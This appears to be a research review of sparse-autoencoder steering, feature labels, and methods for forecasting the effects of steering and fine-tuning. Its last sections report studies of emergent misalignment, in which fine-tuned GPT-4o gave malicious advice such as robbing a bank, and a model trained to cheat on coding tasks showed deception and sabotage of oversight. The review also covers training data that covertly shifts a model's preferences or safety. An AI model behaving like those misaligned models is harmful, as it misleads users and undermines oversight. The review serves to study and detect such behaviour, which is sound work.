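| Method | How it works | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
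| Prompting | Tells the model to include the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns a direction from examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | Adds the difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | Adds the feature's decoder direction | 0.191 | 0.140 |

SAE features did worse than every other method, including a direction computed with only averaging and subtraction, though the difference between those two was small at layer 31. Prompting did far better than any other method. That result matters to anyone who wants to control a model, but it is less relevant to whether labels are accurate, because developers train these models to follow instructions.

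The overall score also mixes the accuracy of the label with the usefulness of the answer. For example, in *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) strengthened a feature labeled "China" and asked the model what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. It wrote a guide to Beijing. The judge gave this answer 2 for the concept and 0 for following the instruction, so its overall score was 0. But the label had correctly predicted the subject of the answer, so the concept rating alone is a better measure of whether a label predicts what steering will do.

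### Features that detect and features that produce

Arad and colleagues thought SAE features had done badly on AxBench partly because of how researchers chose them. They gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens whose logits would rise most if the feature's decoder direction went straight to the model's output. Call this list $\ell$. The input score measures whether the feature is active on the same tokens:

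$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{\text{number of top-activating tokens that are in } \ell}{\text{number of top-activating tokens}}$$

To find the top-activating tokens, the researchers took the token with the strongest response in each of 20 to 100 sentences. If 37 of 45 such tokens are in $\ell$, the input score is 0.82.

The output score measures whether steering makes those tokens more likely. The researchers gave the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and strengthened the feature by a large amount. They then took the highest-ranked token from $\ell$ and combined its rank $r$ and probability $p$, using the vocabulary size $|V|$:

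$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

In practice, the rank has little effect on the output score. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the formula reduces the probability of even a token ranked 1,000th by only 0.4%. The score is therefore close to the highest probability that steering gives to any token on the list.

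A feature in layer 8 shows why the scores can disagree. Its list contains versions of the word "primary", and the feature is also active on that word. Its input score is 0.822, but its output score is only 0.000005. When the researchers steered with it at moderate strength on the prompt "She saw a", the model wrote about a teacher. At high strength, it kept repeating "school". The model seemed to continue as if the previous word had been "primary", which is consistent with a feature that carries information about the latest word to later layers.

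The list for a feature in layer 22 contains versions of "hair". Its input score is 0, so it is active on other tokens, but its output score is 0.808. When steered at a suitable strength, the model continued the same prompt by describing a girl in the crowd, "her hair a mess". Someone who knew only the words that activate each feature would have predicted the wrong result in both cases.

In the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models, features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores and near-zero output scores. The pattern reversed in the last third. Few features scored highly on both, and those that did were often poor choices for steering. One such feature is associated with "contact", but steering with it made the model repeat "lenses".

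To test the output score, Arad and colleagues counted how often tokens from $\ell$ appeared in short steered texts. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing features at random didn't help. Part of the gain comes from choosing later layers, where features averaged about 0.8 without filtering. The test is also close to circular, because the output score measures whether steering promotes certain tokens on one prompt, and the test counts the same tokens on other prompts.

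AxBench is a more independent check because its judge checks for the labeled concept. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (a factor of about 1.9) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (about 1.2). Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their filtered scores with the original AxBench results. Their own unfiltered scores were already higher than the original ones, perhaps because they used different instructions or because the judge is inconsistent.

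Filtering also removes the concepts whose features fail the test, so the filtered average covers fewer concepts than the average for prompting. It doesn't help someone who wants to steer toward one of the removed concepts. The output score comes from a small steering experiment rather than from the label, so the gain from filtering shows that a short trial predicts the effect of steering better than the label does.

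### Labels written from a feature's effects

If labels based on activating texts describe the wrong thing, researchers could base them on the feature's effects instead. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of doing this. In both, a language model writes the label from a set of tokens. The first method uses the tokens that the feature's direction most promotes and suppresses, calculated from the weights as in the list $\ell$. The second strengthens the feature on 32 random prompts and uses the tokens whose logits change most.

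One study tested how well a label describes a feature's effects by generating three sets of texts, one while steering with that feature and two while steering with random features. A judge model then had to pick the set that matched the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, the judge chose correctly 49.2% of the time with labels based on activating texts, 56.5% with labels based on the weights, and 54.9% with labels based on logit changes. Combining several kinds of label raised the best result to about 66%.

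This test comes closer than AxBench to measuring how well labels predict the effects of steering, because it doesn't penalize an answer for ignoring the user's instruction. If the judge either recognizes the right set or guesses at random, a score of 49.2% means it recognized the right set for about 24% of the features, since 24% plus a third of the remaining 76% is about 49%. The same calculation gives about 35% for labels based on the weights and about 49% for the best combination. These figures are rough, because some labels surely help the judge without letting it identify the right set with certainty. But even the best labels seem to leave many effects unexplained.

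Labels based on activating texts were usually better at predicting which new sentences would activate a feature. To test this, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and five that should not. A label passed if the feature was more active on the first five. The two kinds of label describe different parts of what a feature does, and the most useful description may need both. For example, one feature was active mainly on text about competition in business and finance but promoted words about war. Together, these facts suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither label would suggest alone.

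The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the label based on effects was a broader version of the other. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear connection. Labels that had failed a test would probably have agreed less often.

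Labels based on effects can help predict what activates a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features with no known activating text and built test prompts from the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream but only 9.1% of those from MLP layers. Each feature had about 1,600 prompts, and some could have activated it by chance, so a comparison with random words would help show how much the labels contributed.

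### Better selection

The results from 2025 suggested that steering failed because researchers chose features by what activates them. Jørgensen and Hansen show that choosing features this way can work well if the labels are better. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they checked whether the share of tokens on which the feature was active could identify the posts with that tag. They discarded rare tags and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches.

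On AxBench, features from several of the websites steered about as well as LoRA but less well than prompting. The gap to prompting mostly closed on the concept rating alone. Performance fell only slightly when the researchers left out the output score. So the labels predicted the effects of steering fairly well, even though they were based entirely on what activates the features. Arad and colleagues, however, had concluded that activations are a poor guide to which features steer well.

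One possible explanation is that the tags favor features that stay active throughout a discussion of a topic, while ordinary labeling relies on the tokens that activate a feature most strongly. A feature that responds to one word may only pass information about that word to later layers. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) points out that the usual ways of selecting features don't generally separate abstract features from ones tied to particular tokens.

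Jørgensen and Hansen also made the task easier. They chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one for all features. Their labels were simpler, which probably explains why prompting improved too. They kept only the best matches, so the results don't apply to a typical feature. They also couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well with the same method. But the judge was sometimes too strict. When steered with a feature labeled "ornithology", the model described Walt Disney as a "mousey-looking bird" that grew up among finches, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept.

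Other researchers avoid relying on a single label by combining many features. They compare each feature's activations on texts with and without the desired behavior, rank the features by the difference, and add up the directions of the highest-ranked ones. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) lists many recent methods that do this. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) found that the ranking is also an imperfect guide. When they replaced half of the top 100 features with randomly chosen ones from ranks 50 to 150, some of the resulting sets steered better than the original.

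They suspected that SAEs often split one concept into several similar features, only some of which rank highly. Their method therefore reserves some places for features whose directions closely resemble those of the top-ranked ones. The table shows success rates in percent on two tasks. In "knowledge conflicts", the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training.

| Model and task | No steering | Difference in means, without an SAE | Best of four SAE methods | Best SAE method with similar features added |
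|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 38.2 | 45.0 | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 38.5 | 42.5 | 50.0 | 50.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, knowledge conflicts | 38.1 | 63.6 | 70.0 | 71.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, knowledge conflicts | 41.1 | 60.3 | 59.8 | 60.1 |

SAE methods clearly beat the simple baseline in three of the four cases, unlike in AxBench, but picking the best of four methods gives them an advantage. Adding similar features helped only a little. These results support SAEs as a steering tool, but not the usefulness of their labels, because the researchers chose the features by statistics without needing to know what they meant.

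### Random features that pass the same tests

Korznikov and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that an SAE may do well on standard tests without having found the model's real features. They first tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions. In the more realistic version of this test, SAEs explained 71% of the variation in the data, but three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%.

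They then trained SAEs on real models while keeping some of the SAEs' weights at or near their random starting values. On Gemma-2-2B, these SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones on how well automatic labels describe when features are active (0.87 against 0.90), and just as well on a test of targeted changes to facts (0.73 against 0.72). If a mostly random SAE can score this well, a high score is weak evidence that the labels describe real parts of the model.

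One of the random versions still let training turn each decoder direction, as long as its cosine with its starting direction stayed at least 0.8. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular feature, so training can turn it until its cosine with that feature is about 0.6 (because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$). That could be enough to capture much of a real feature. The other versions are stricter controls because they fix the encoder or decoder completely. None of these tests measured whether a label predicts what the model will write under steering. Repeating Jørgensen and Hansen's experiment with a partly random SAE would show how much of their success depends on the learned features and how much on careful selection.

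### Effects that change with context and strength

Even a real, well-chosen feature may not have a single effect that a label could describe. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts and recorded how the logits changed. In three types of SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, removing a feature changed the logits in a consistent direction for few of the features.

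How consistent a feature's effects were depended partly on its function. Some features help the model repeat a word that followed the same phrase earlier in the prompt. Because that word differs between prompts, so does the logit that falls when one of these features is removed. A label such as "copies the earlier word" could be accurate and still give no fixed direction for steering. Features linked to facts, such as a city's country, had more regular effects, but those effects usually involved several directions too. All the SAEs came from layer 12 of 26, and Arad and colleagues found low output scores in the middle layers, so features nearer the output may behave more consistently.

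The effect of steering can also reverse as the strength changes. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that was active when the model wrote phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", which suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Going by the label, increasing the strength should make such disclaimers more common. The researchers asked the model questions about its identity and collected 96 answers at each strength.

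| Steering strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

The prediction held when the researchers weakened the feature but failed when they strengthened it. At +500, the model often described itself as deep in contemplation instead. Only 12 of the 96 answers passed a check for varied wording, so the new style may be partly a sign that steering damaged the model's output. A similarly labeled feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. Weakening it reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers and raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%. These answers were about as fluent as unsteered ones.

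Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then searched the 50 top-ranked Qwen features for similar switches, using preregistered criteria, and found no other coherent case. They attribute this to the model's text becoming repetitive at the steering strengths where its style changes, so the search doesn't show how common such switches would be in a model that stayed fluent.

Labels can also fail to predict the effect of steering several features together. The researchers weakened three Qwen features labeled "philosophy-of-mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". Weakening any one of them at a strength of −500 left unrelated tasks intact. Weakening all three at that strength sometimes replaced the content of answers with meaningless codes, even in soup recipes, which nothing in the labels suggested would be affected. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers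 disturbed the activations by a similar amount in random directions. Five other sets of three features produced no such codes in 360 answers, although they damaged the text in other ways.

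## Forecasting steering side effects from feature statistics

A short steering trial predicts a feature's effects better than its label does, but it requires steering with every candidate. Computing statistics about each feature first and trying only the promising ones would take less compute. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested whether such statistics can identify features that steer cleanly, with a similar effect in every context and little disturbance to other features. These forecasts don't cover what a feature will make the model write, so a user would still need a label or a trial for that.

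### Stability and collateral spread

Duan took 300 SAE features from each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Duan added each feature's decoder direction, at a strength of 1, to the activations at the last token of short Wikipedia passages. Some passages strongly activated the feature, some hardly activated it, and some were chosen at random.

Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in all the logits in context $i$, and $\bar\Delta$ the average change over $n$ contexts. Stability is the average cosine between the two:

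$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(\Delta_i, \bar\Delta)$$

If the push has the same effect in two thirds of the contexts and the opposite effect in the rest, the cosines are 1 and −1, and $S$ is 0.33. A second version ignores the signs of the cosines and would give this feature a value of 1, because all its effects lie along one line.

Collateral spread counts how many features in a later layer change by more than 0.05, and divides the average count by the average size of the change in the logits:

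$$\tilde{C} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \#\{j : |\Delta u_{i,j}| > 0.05\}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert \Delta_i \rVert}$$

Here $\Delta u_{i,j}$ is the change in later feature $j$. Without the division, a feature that does almost nothing would appear to have few side effects. The count includes later features that represent the intended effect, so $\tilde{C}$ measures how widely a push spreads, not how much harm it does.

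The pushes were very small. In the three models for which Duan lists the change in next-token probabilities, the average change was at most about 0.007 nats, roughly the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 56% of the time. Steering that visibly changes what a model writes needs much larger pushes, and forecasts that work for small pushes may not work for these.

### Why a crowded direction should disturb more features

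Duan computed four groups of statistics before steering. The first describes the geometry of the SAE's weights, including crowding, the average absolute cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and its nearest neighbors. The second covers how often and how strongly the feature is active on ordinary text, and the third, which other features tend to be active with it. The fourth describes the direct effect of the feature's decoder direction on the logits.

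A first-order approximation suggests why crowding should matter. Let $\phi_j(h)$ be the strength of later feature $j$ as a function of the activations $h$. For a small push of strength $\alpha$ along direction $d$:

$$\phi_j(h + \alpha d) - \phi_j(h) \approx \alpha\,\nabla\phi_j(h)\cdot d$$

Feature $j$ is most sensitive to changes in $h$ along its gradient $\nabla\phi_j(h)$, so steering along $d$ changes every later feature whose gradient has a large enough dot product with $d$.

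Suppose there are two dimensions and four features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0.96, 0.28), C = (0.96, −0.28) and D = (0, 1). A, B and C point in similar directions, and D is far from all three. Suppose each direction has one later feature that is sensitive to it, and that a change counts if it is larger than 0.5.

| Push | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C | Change in D | Features moved |
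|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along A, strength 1 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 | 3 |
| Along D, strength 1 | 0 | 0.28 | −0.28 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Along A, strength 2 | 2.00 | 1.92 | 1.92 | 0 | 3 |
| Along D, strength 2 | 0 | 0.56 | −0.56 | 2.00 | 3 |

At a strength of 1, the crowded direction moves three features past the cutoff and the isolated direction moves only its own. At a strength of 2, the isolated direction also moves features B and C past the cutoff, so both directions move the same number of features.

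The weak point is the assumption that later features are sensitive to the same directions as earlier ones. Hoang and colleagues point out that a decoder direction determines the immediate change to the activations but not how later layers pass it on. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) offers some support for a linear approximation. On related prompts, such as several about dogs, a few directions dominated each layer's response to small changes. The responses were also similar across these prompts, but Duan's passages were much more varied than the prompts were.

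### How well the statistics ranked features

Duan used a linear regression to combine the statistics into a forecast, fitting it on four fifths of a model's features and forecasting the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every feature had been held out once. The table gives rank correlations between forecast and result, which are 1 if the forecast puts the features in the right order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. A forecast with a correlation of 0.55 typically ranks about 7 out of 10 pairs of features correctly. In the table, "combined" means all the statistics except how strongly the feature activates.

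| Model | Stability: how often active | Stability: how strongly active | Stability: combined | Later features moved: how often active | Later features moved: how strongly active | Later features moved: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.59 | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
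| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

The combined forecast beat both simple baselines in every model, though by a smaller margin in Gemma. Gemma's stability was also almost unpredictable in the version that ignores signs (0.03).

Llama's 0.63 is partly due to its decoder directions, which vary in length, unlike those of the other three SAEs. Adding each direction at the same strength therefore pushes some features harder than others, and harder pushes move more later features. A fairer target is the number of later features moved per unit of effect, for which the combined forecast reached 0.47 in Llama, compared with 0.23 for activation strength.

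Forecasting side effects for features left out of the regression's training data still requires steering with other features first. Duan steered with 240 features in each model to fit the regression that ranked the other 60. The method saves effort only for someone who wants to screen thousands of features in one SAE.

### Choosing features before steering with them

The more practical test used the forecasts to select features. Duan ranked held-out features by predicted cleanliness, which combines high stability (ignoring signs) with low collateral spread, then took 25 to 32 from each end of the ranking and steered with both groups on new passages. A strong result, as defined in advance, required a statistically significant difference between the groups on both measures.

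| Model | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Collateral per effect, predicted clean | Collateral per effect, predicted messy | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 | Both |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 | Stability |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 | Collateral |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 | Collateral |

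Only GPT-2 improved on both measures, and its collateral result was not significant after the stricter of two corrections for multiple comparisons. That result also disappeared when Duan doubled the steering strength, as it does in the two-dimensional example, but the stability advantage remained. In Pythia, the features predicted to be clean also had larger effects, so the two groups weren't fully comparable. Llama's collateral result is the most convincing because it remained significant after both corrections and the two groups had effects of nearly the same size.

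The random features that Duan also tested are a better comparison than the messy ones, because they show what someone might get by choosing features without a forecast. In Gemma, random features and those predicted to be clean had nearly identical collateral scores, 0.434 and 0.433. The forecast was useful for avoiding some bad features but not for finding unusually good ones. In GPT-2, the features predicted to be clean were more stable than random ones, but their lower collateral could have been due to chance. In Pythia, they were clearly more stable than random ones.

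The regression used in the screening had no access to the results for the held-out features or the new passages, and the criterion was fixed beforehand, but the forecasts and results were published together. For GPT-2, Duan reports only a selection based on geometry, while the table's results for the other models use the combined statistics.

### A different best predictor in each model

Crowding was the best single predictor of both measures only in GPT-2, where its correlation with the number of later features moved was 0.47. In Pythia and Llama, the size of the direct effect on the logits best predicted the number of later features moved. In Gemma, the length of the feature's encoder vector was the most informative statistic, with a correlation of 0.35 with stability. This variation suggests that crowding is not a general cause of the side effects, since a general cause should be a good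 predictor in every model. These correlations are the highest of many that Duan calculated on all 300 features, so they are after-the-fact findings and probably somewhat too high.

Duan concludes that the method transfers between models but that no particular mechanism does. The method transfers only in a limited sense, because each model needed its own regression, fitted to its own steering results. When Duan switched to a Llama SAE with four times as many features, the statistics still predicted side effects, but the main selection no longer significantly improved either measure.

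Duan suggests that differences between the SAEs explain the pattern. The choice of layer could also matter. Pythia had only one layer after the point of steering and GPT-2 had four, compared with 13 in Gemma and 15 in Llama. With fewer layers left, the context has less opportunity to change the effect of steering, which fits the much higher stability in Pythia and GPT-2. Gemma's effects were hardly consistent. With the signs included, its two groups had stability scores of 0.10 and 0.08, compared with about 0.06 expected for 256 effects in unrelated directions. Hoang and colleagues found similarly inconsistent effects at the same layer of the same model. Steering at several depths in one model would show how much of the difference comes from depth.

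### How strong a push a feature needs

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) used crowding to forecast the strength at which steering a feature changes the model's behavior. They selected features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, dropped those with almost no effect on the output (a check similar to the output score of Arad and colleagues), and steered the rest at eight strengths from 0.25 to 20. For each feature, they recorded the lowest strength that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

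More crowded features tended to reach the threshold at lower steering strengths. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength was between about −0.3 and −0.55 in most of the Gemma 2 settings, and weaker in Llama. These figures exclude features that never reached the threshold, which a forecaster couldn't identify beforehand. Including them makes the Gemma correlations somewhat weaker.

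The two-dimensional example also suggests why crowding could make steering easier. If A, B and C all promote refusal, a push along A at a strength of 1 raises the three by a total of 2.92, so steering along A takes only about a third of the strength that an isolated feature would need. Khan and colleagues checked this explanation in one setting and found that the neighbors of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with a "refusal direction" as the neighbors of hard-to-steer features. But they defined that direction as the average of the selected features' own directions, so a feature surrounded by other selected features would tend to have aligned neighbors anyway.

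The forecasts put features in roughly the right order but gave little indication of the strength each one needed. Khan and colleagues' regression for predicting that strength explained almost none of the variation among held-out features. One reason is that the required strengths hardly varied. In one Gemma setting, 87 of the 88 features that reached the threshold did so at 2, 3 or 5, so always guessing 3, without using geometry, would have been within one step of the right answer for all 87.

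Crowding predicted the required steering strength better than a low-compute steering trial in the one setting where Khan and colleagues compared them. Its rank correlation with the required strength was −0.44, against −0.34 for the change in refusals at a strength of 1. A trial can be more informative if it measures more than the refusal rate. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) forecasts steering success from the model's activations during the first few steered tokens. For new combinations of familiar concepts and prompts, its forecasts reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of around 0.8. These forecasts are useful for stopping a bad run early, but they can only be made once steering has begun.

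The relationship with crowding was absent at the deepest layer tested in the smaller Gemma model. In Qwen3-8B it reversed, because the features that never reached the threshold tended to be crowded. Among the features that did respond, crowding predicted nothing. After seeing the Qwen result, Khan and colleagues attributed it to how the SAE was trained.

Together, the two papers suggest a possible trade-off, in which crowded features can be steered at lower strength but disturb more of the network. This trade-off may not exist in practice, since steering a feature at only a third of the strength also disturbs its neighbors less. Khan and colleagues plan to measure side effects in later work, at a common strength and at the lowest strength that works for each feature.

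### Whether these forecasts show mechanistic understanding

Duan's regression uses a network's internals without depending on an explanation of what they do, like the attention statistics that forecast which bracket rule a network would follow. It doesn't identify a computation, and its coefficients must be refitted for each model. Duan describes the first-order argument as motivation only. The results show that the weights and activations contain information about side effects, but are weak evidence for any account of how the side effects arise.

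*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) comes closer to a mechanistic forecast, though it steers with differences in means rather than SAE features. Before steering, Billa applies the model's output matrix to the activations at an intermediate layer, as if the network ended there, and measures how often the right answer ranks first. Billa's explanation is that steering works when the added direction already points toward the target word in the model's output space.

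That account is a better guide to where steering works than probe accuracy is. In Gemma-2-2B, the output matrix gave no right answers when applied to the early and middle layers, and steering there had no effect, even though a trained probe could identify the concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer. Billa had to steer at layer 22 of 26 to turn prompts about London toward Paris, and the completion for "Big Ben is located in" then became "the heart of Paris, France".

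Across 24 concepts and five models, the measure's rank correlation with the largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91. That is partly because many concepts scored near zero on both. Among the rest, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the models and at least 0.84 in the other three. Billa built these concepts, all with two possible answers, after a comparison of more varied tasks had shown no significant relationship. The account does help explain one of its failures. The measure was moderately high for odd and even numbers, but steering failed, and "odd" ranked only 13,440th among the words promoted by the added direction.

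*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) tested steering vectors on 36 sets of questions about a model's behavior and personality. The vectors were more reliable when the individual examples used to build them pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behavior were well separated along the vector. Both measures are statistics, but they also support a specific explanation, that a steering vector works badly when the model doesn't represent the behavior along a single direction.

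Duan's first-order formula could support a riskier forecast than the regression does. For any feature and passage, it gives a predicted change for every later feature, so a researcher could list in advance which ones should move, in which direction and by how much. Calculating those changes would take about as much computing as steering on that passage, so the forecast would not be useful for screening, but it would test the explanation directly.

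## Forecasts about fine-tuning and about large deployed models

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Unlike a steering vector, which has no effect once researchers stop adding it, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and it can change behavior that nobody meant to change. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. If a model's character corresponds to directions in its activations, researchers might be able to use those directions to predict bad behavior before training starts, or at least before tests detect it.

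### Projecting training data onto a trait

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues showed that directions in a model's activations predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces. According to the summary in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), they found each direction by prompting the model to show a trait, prompting it to suppress the trait, and taking the difference in activations.

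To score a dataset, researchers can compare its responses with the ones the model would have written itself:

$$\Delta P = \left(\bar{a}_{\text{data}} - \bar{a}_{\text{model}}\right)\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $v$ is the trait's direction, $\bar{a}_{\text{data}}$ is the average activation on the dataset's responses, and $\bar{a}_{\text{model}}$ is the average on the model's own responses to the same prompts. Suppose a dataset of movie villain dialogue has an average projection of 4 on an "evil" direction. If the model's own responses also average 4, the difference is 0 and training on the dataset should have little effect on the trait. If they average 1, the difference is 3, and the forecast is that training will make the model more evil.

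Generating the model's own response to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so *DataShield* (2026) instead uses the activation at the last token of the prompt. It also uses a direction for compliance, meaning the tendency to go along with a request. The researchers scored ordinary instruction data this way and used it to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples made the models much more likely to comply with harmful requests, while training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones preserved their safety.

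This is a guided test with a good comparison, because both sets came from data that looks harmless. But the test doesn't show that activations were necessary. The researchers also had a language model rate each example's compliance from its text, and used the ratings as evidence that the projection measures compliance. Someone could perhaps have picked much the same examples from the ratings alone.

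*Where is the Mind?* gives one reason why projections might forecast the effects of training. Fine-tuning can in effect add a constant vector $b$ to the residual stream, and if $b = \alpha v$, where $v$ is a persona vector, it does exactly what steering does. But a forecast also requires the direction to keep its meaning as the weights change. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence that it can, since directions taken from early in the training of OLMo-3-7B still steered the finished chat model on the four traits tested. However, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes a direction that the standard method couldn't extract, which would leave a forecaster with nothing to project onto. The researchers had to take the direction from a related fine-tuned model.

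### Training data with no visible connection to the trait

Training data can also change a model's preferences without mentioning them. In one case, a model came to prefer an animal after training on sequences of numbers. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast such changes without training the model on the data. They averaged the model's activations at the last token of each training example. They then added a multiple of that average to the model's activations while it answered test questions, and used its answers as the forecast.

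The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the target when asked for its favorite animal, place or leader, in percent.

| Target | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The first two forecasts are close. The third has the right direction but is far too low, at 22% compared with an actual 98.4%. The fourth has the wrong direction. Fine-tuning on a comparison dataset without the hidden bias lowered the model's preference for New York to 0.8%, so fine-tuning seems to have had a general effect that the method missed.

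Neither a keyword search nor a reading by GPT-4o flagged any of the datasets. The comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had built the datasets by removing whatever people and language models could connect to the target, so text screening was almost bound to fail.

The researchers also tried a range of strengths for the added average and reported the best result as the forecast. With 32 examples of the Reagan data, the forecast was 18.8% at a strength of 1, 21.4% at 2 and 3.2% at 3. A user could rule out the highest strengths because they produce nonsense, but would still have to choose among the others without knowing the actual result.

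For safety, the method was barely more accurate than forecasting no change. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of the test prompts. After fine-tuning on four datasets, the rates were between 41.85% and 47.85%. The method's forecasts were off by 4.0 percentage points on average, and a forecast of no change would have been off by 4.2.

The forecasts take less compute than training (449 seconds against 2,519 for the panda data), so they could help researchers decide which datasets to examine more closely, but they are unreliable estimates of how much a model will change.

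### A persona feature that rises before the misbehavior

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead looked for a warning sign after fine-tuning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Each dataset made the model broadly misaligned. For example, after training on bad advice about cars, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

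To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside the models, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning, steered with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they labeled "toxic persona", is active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

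One explanation for this broader misalignment is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training data, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, along with that character's other habits. Consistent with this explanation, after fine-tuning on insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, 35 training steps on correct health advice unrelated to code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.5%.

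The researchers then mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active with 5% bad data, when the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Each mixture produced a separate model, so the result doesn't show that the feature rises before misaligned answers appear within a single training run.

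It is also unclear whether an alarm at 5% is correct. The models that set it off passed the test, so a developer who trusted the test would call it a false alarm. The best evidence for the feature comes from a model trained to cheat on coding problems. That model also scored 0% on the main test, but the feature was more active than usual, and other tests found more deception and sabotage of oversight. The researchers had chosen the feature using models trained on bad advice, so it wasn't selected to catch this case. The feature also separated aligned from misaligned models perfectly in the main experiments, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had picked it partly for its consistency across those models.

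A developer might catch the same problem by reading the data. If 5% of the examples are bad, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. This only helps if the developer can recognize a bad example. Advice never to see a doctor is easy to spot, but a subtly wrong dose is much harder.

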